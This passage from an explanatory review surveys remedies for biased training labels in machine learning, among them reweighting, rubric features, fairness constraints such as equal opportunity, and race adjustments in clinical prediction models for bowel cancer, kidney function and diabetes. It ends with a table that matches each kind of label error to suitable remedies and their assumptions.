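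In the simulated example of arrests and policing, the same approach was nearly as accurate as training on actual offending, and its errors were no longer correlated with the level of policing. But it needed a good estimate of how policing relates to offending, and a wrong estimate brought the systematic errors back. Researchers can use blood tests to check the assumptions about diabetes, but they have no equivalent check for crime because true crime rates are unknown. The crime model is therefore mainly useful for showing how much the predictions change when the assumptions do.

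### Reweighting towards a fair truth

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, do not use error rates but make a stronger assumption, that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness criterion, such as equal shares of men and women being qualified. They also assume that the biased labels are otherwise as close to the true ones as possible, as one might expect from raters who try to be accurate but are prejudiced.

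If the criterion is equal shares, a person's true odds of a positive label are the recorded odds multiplied by a constant for that person's group. Suppose half the applicants are women, and the constant is 1.5 for women and 1/1.5 for men. A woman with a recorded 40% chance of a positive label and a man with a recorded 60% chance then both have a true chance of 50%. To get this result, the developer weights women's positive examples by 0.6 and their negative ones by 0.4, and does the reverse for men.

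The algorithm finds the constant by repeatedly training a model, checking the criterion, and giving more weight to the positive examples of whichever group has too few positive predictions. Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumptions, training on the weighted data is equivalent to training on the true labels with a slightly different mix of cases. They also report that the method achieved fairness better than standard approaches on common test datasets.

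However, satisfying a criterion doesn't show that the method has recovered the truth. If 50% of the men and 40% of the women were actually qualified, the method would still move the two shares closer together. The method suits cases where there is good independent evidence that the groups are alike.

### Removing gender from the features, or choosing better ones

In the admissions experiment, Isley and colleagues added a known bias against women to the scores, then compared four ways to stop the features from carrying that bias into the model.

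Redaction replaces names, pronouns and similar signals with neutral terms. As described earlier, enough signs of gender remained after redaction (an AUC of 81.3%) for a model to learn much of the bias.

Orthogonalisation instead removes whatever is correlated with gender from the text embeddings. If it succeeded completely, the admitted class would have the same share of women as the applicants, which would be unfair if the women were better qualified on average. In the experiment, the orthogonalised model admitted a lower-scoring class than the rubric model described below. It also still showed moderate bias, because orthogonalisation had removed the correlation with gender but not all information about it.

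Marginalisation scores a male and a female version of each application and averages them:

score = w × h(T(X, m)) + (1 − w) × h(T(X, f)),

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Both versions then get the same score, so the model passes the correspondence test. But it may punish the wrong people. Even without added bias, the original model had favoured the female version by 0.64 points, apparently to make up for missing information. With equal weights, averaging would take about 0.32 points from each woman and give them to each man. The admissions officers had not been favouring women, since men and women with the same qualifications had received similar scores. The marginalised model therefore admitted substantially fewer women than the rubric model, and a weaker class.

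Isley and colleagues recommend a method that keeps only what the admissions staff considered important in an application, rather than removing gender from everything in it. They drew up a rubric of 396 items: 335 from transcripts (such as grades in microeconomics), 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored each application on every item.

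A model could predict gender from these rubric items with an AUC of only 61.7%, where 50% is chance. The admissions model built on them showed almost no bias in the correspondence test, regardless of how much bias the researchers had added to the labels. The classes it admitted were also the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric items improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, which is consistent with the rule for leaving out features.

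The test conditions favoured the rubric, though, because the researchers based it on the guide that officers had used to produce the "true" scores, and revised it when early models disagreed sharply with the officers. An organisation without a clear scoring guide would probably benefit less. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that writing a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and that they tested theirs at only one programme.

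They also point out that a rubric can't stop biased labels from distorting the weights on legitimate criteria. If women do more public service and the raters mark women down, a model may learn to give public service too little weight. To test a similar problem, they added a bias towards applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still passed the correspondence test and admitted more women than the model based on embeddings. But the quality of its admitted class fell as the bias grew, because degree subject was on the rubric.

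### Equalising rates between groups

A developer can also leave the data unchanged and constrain the model's decisions so that a chosen rate is equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal shares of positive decisions. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in each group. Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The last two depend on labels, so errors in the labels can make a good model look unfair.

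Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 50 who are qualified, but past reviewers marked 20 of the qualified people in group B, chosen at random, as unqualified. A perfect model would accept the 50 qualified people in each group. Tested against the recorded labels, it would have these rates:

| Rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share accepted | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 50 of 50 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
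| False positive rate | 0 of 50 (0%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

Equalised odds would rule this model out, while equal opportunity would allow it. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies errors of this form and proves that, under certain conditions, training on the biased labels with an equal opportunity constraint recovers the best possible model. A suitable reweighting of the data also works, but equalised odds and demographic parity are inadequate. Demographic parity allows the perfect model in this example, but would not if 60 people in group A and 40 in group B were qualified.

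The result for equal opportunity depends on reviewers having missed qualified people at random. It can fail when the outcome is known only for people whom the system accepts, and someone has to guess it for the rest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in this case

recorded true positive rate = true rate × κ,

where κ is the real number of positives divided by the recorded number. Suppose a lender accepts 80% of the people recorded as creditworthy in each of two groups. In the first group the records are complete, so κ is 1. In the second, 50 people are creditworthy but the records show only 40, so κ is 1.25. The true rates are then 80% and 64%, although the recorded ones are equal. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* makes a similar point about image labels, where closing a gap measured against faulty outlines could make the real one larger.

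Adriaensen and colleagues ran simulations in which they controlled the amount and kind of bias. When the groups were truly alike, methods that enforce demographic parity generally removed the disparity, but their accuracy on unbiased data was limited. When the groups differed, these methods still forced the disparity to zero. A model with the correct error rates built into its training removed only the part caused by the bias, leaving a disparity close to the real difference.

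The researchers found something similar with real people's errors. Annotators had predicted whether 856 students would pass an exam, after priming that biased them against boys. The parity methods seemed better than the method that modelled the bias when tested against those predictions, but they were worse when tested against the actual exam results.

Equalising rates can do harm even when the labels are good. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, consider diabetes screening, which they assume benefits anyone whose risk is above 1.5%. In their data, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients were above that level. To screen the riskiest 85% of each group, a clinic would have to lower the threshold for White patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. It would then test White patients who had little to gain and turn away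 Asian patients with a risk of 2%. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups much worse off.

### Should a model use race to correct for poor data?

Since records are often worse for some groups than for others, a model might predict better if its inputs included each person's group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this idea on predictions of bowel cancer. Family history is a risk factor for the disease, but earlier studies had found that it is better known and documented for White patients. A record with no family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient than for a White one.

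The study followed 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, of whom 69% were Black. Black participants were more likely than White participants not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report a case of bowel cancer in the family (5.9% against 8.4%), although they developed the disease slightly more often. A reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing bowel cancer within ten years among White participants, but with almost no difference in odds among Black participants (0.98 times).

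A model without race applied one compromise weight on family history to everyone, underestimating risk for Black participants and overestimating it for White participants. Adding race, and letting the weight on family history differ by race, made the predictions better calibrated for both groups. Overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk.

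Poor records may explain less of this than the study's title suggests. Suppose a family history multiplies risk by 1.8, and 10% of Black participants with no recorded history had one. The measured ratio would still be about 1.7, so missing histories alone can't explain why it was close to 1. False reports, chance or real differences between the groups must have contributed. The adjusted model also gave Black participants without a reported history 1.38 times the odds of cancer, which Zink and colleagues think probably reflects several causes, including less screening and worse access to care. These higher odds must account for most of the change in the high-risk group, because only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history at all.

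Even so, the general argument is sound, because if a feature means different things in two groups, a single weight will be wrong for at least one of them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found a related benefit from including race and ethnicity in a diabetes model, though there the groups differed in risk rather than in records. Without race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have one they didn't need.

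The main objection to race adjustments is their record in medicine. A standard formula for kidney function raised the estimates for Black patients by about 16%, on the assumption that Black Americans had more muscle. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, this made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) warned that race adjustments may direct more attention and resources to White patients. Some medical societies have since dropped the adjustments. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that race and ethnicity should not be used to interpret lung-function tests.

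Another objection is that race is only a rough stand-in for whatever causes the difference. Many Black patients know their family history well, and a model that discounts it for all of them will be wrong about those patients. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a way to find the individual factors that race stands in for. It uses British and American lung function data to select variables that explain the differences between racial groups, then builds equations without race and compares them with race-adjusted ones. For cancer, a clinic could record whether anyone had asked about the patient's family history and whether the patient knew it.

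Using race or other protected group membership also raises social and legal objections. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that excluding race may help guard against the idea that racial differences in health are biological, but argue that it worsens care for patients in every group. Mikhaeil and colleagues note that using protected group membership may break American law on equal treatment, even when there are good statistical reasons for using it.

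Statistically, whether adding race helps a model depends on which part of the data is faulty. It can help when the outcome is recorded well but the features are not. This seems to be true of the cancer data, which drew on state cancer registries and death records. When the label is biased by race, adding race can help a model reproduce the bias, as it did with the hospital's spending data. Zink and colleagues make the same exception for biased labels.

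### Matching the remedy to the error

The table lists the main kinds of error with the remedies that suit them.

| Error | Suitable remedies | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The label records the wrong thing, such as spending instead of need | Change the label, or leave out features that mainly predict the error | A better measure exists, or the developer knows how each feature relates to the construct |
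| A yes/no label is wrong more often in one group | Correct the predictions or the training penalties | The error rates are known and are the same for everyone in a group |
| The label is wrong for a reason that researchers understand | Bayesian measurement model | The description of the recording process is right, and outside evidence supplies what the data can't |
| Raters favoured one group | New ratings, or rubric features | The new raters are fair, or the rubric covers what matters and the bias doesn't distort its weights |
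| Positive labels are missing at random in one group | Equal opportunity constraint, or reweighting | The groups are alike in the relevant respects |
| Treatment changed both the outcome and its label | Joint correction | The data include all the reasons for treatment, and everyone had some chance of each decision |
| Outcomes are known only for selected cases | Random sampling, or inverse-propensity weighting | Every kind of case had a known chance of selection above zero |
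| A feature is less reliable for one group | Better records, or group membership as an input | The label is sound, and the law allows the use of group membership |
| A group has too few examples | More data | The labels are correct |
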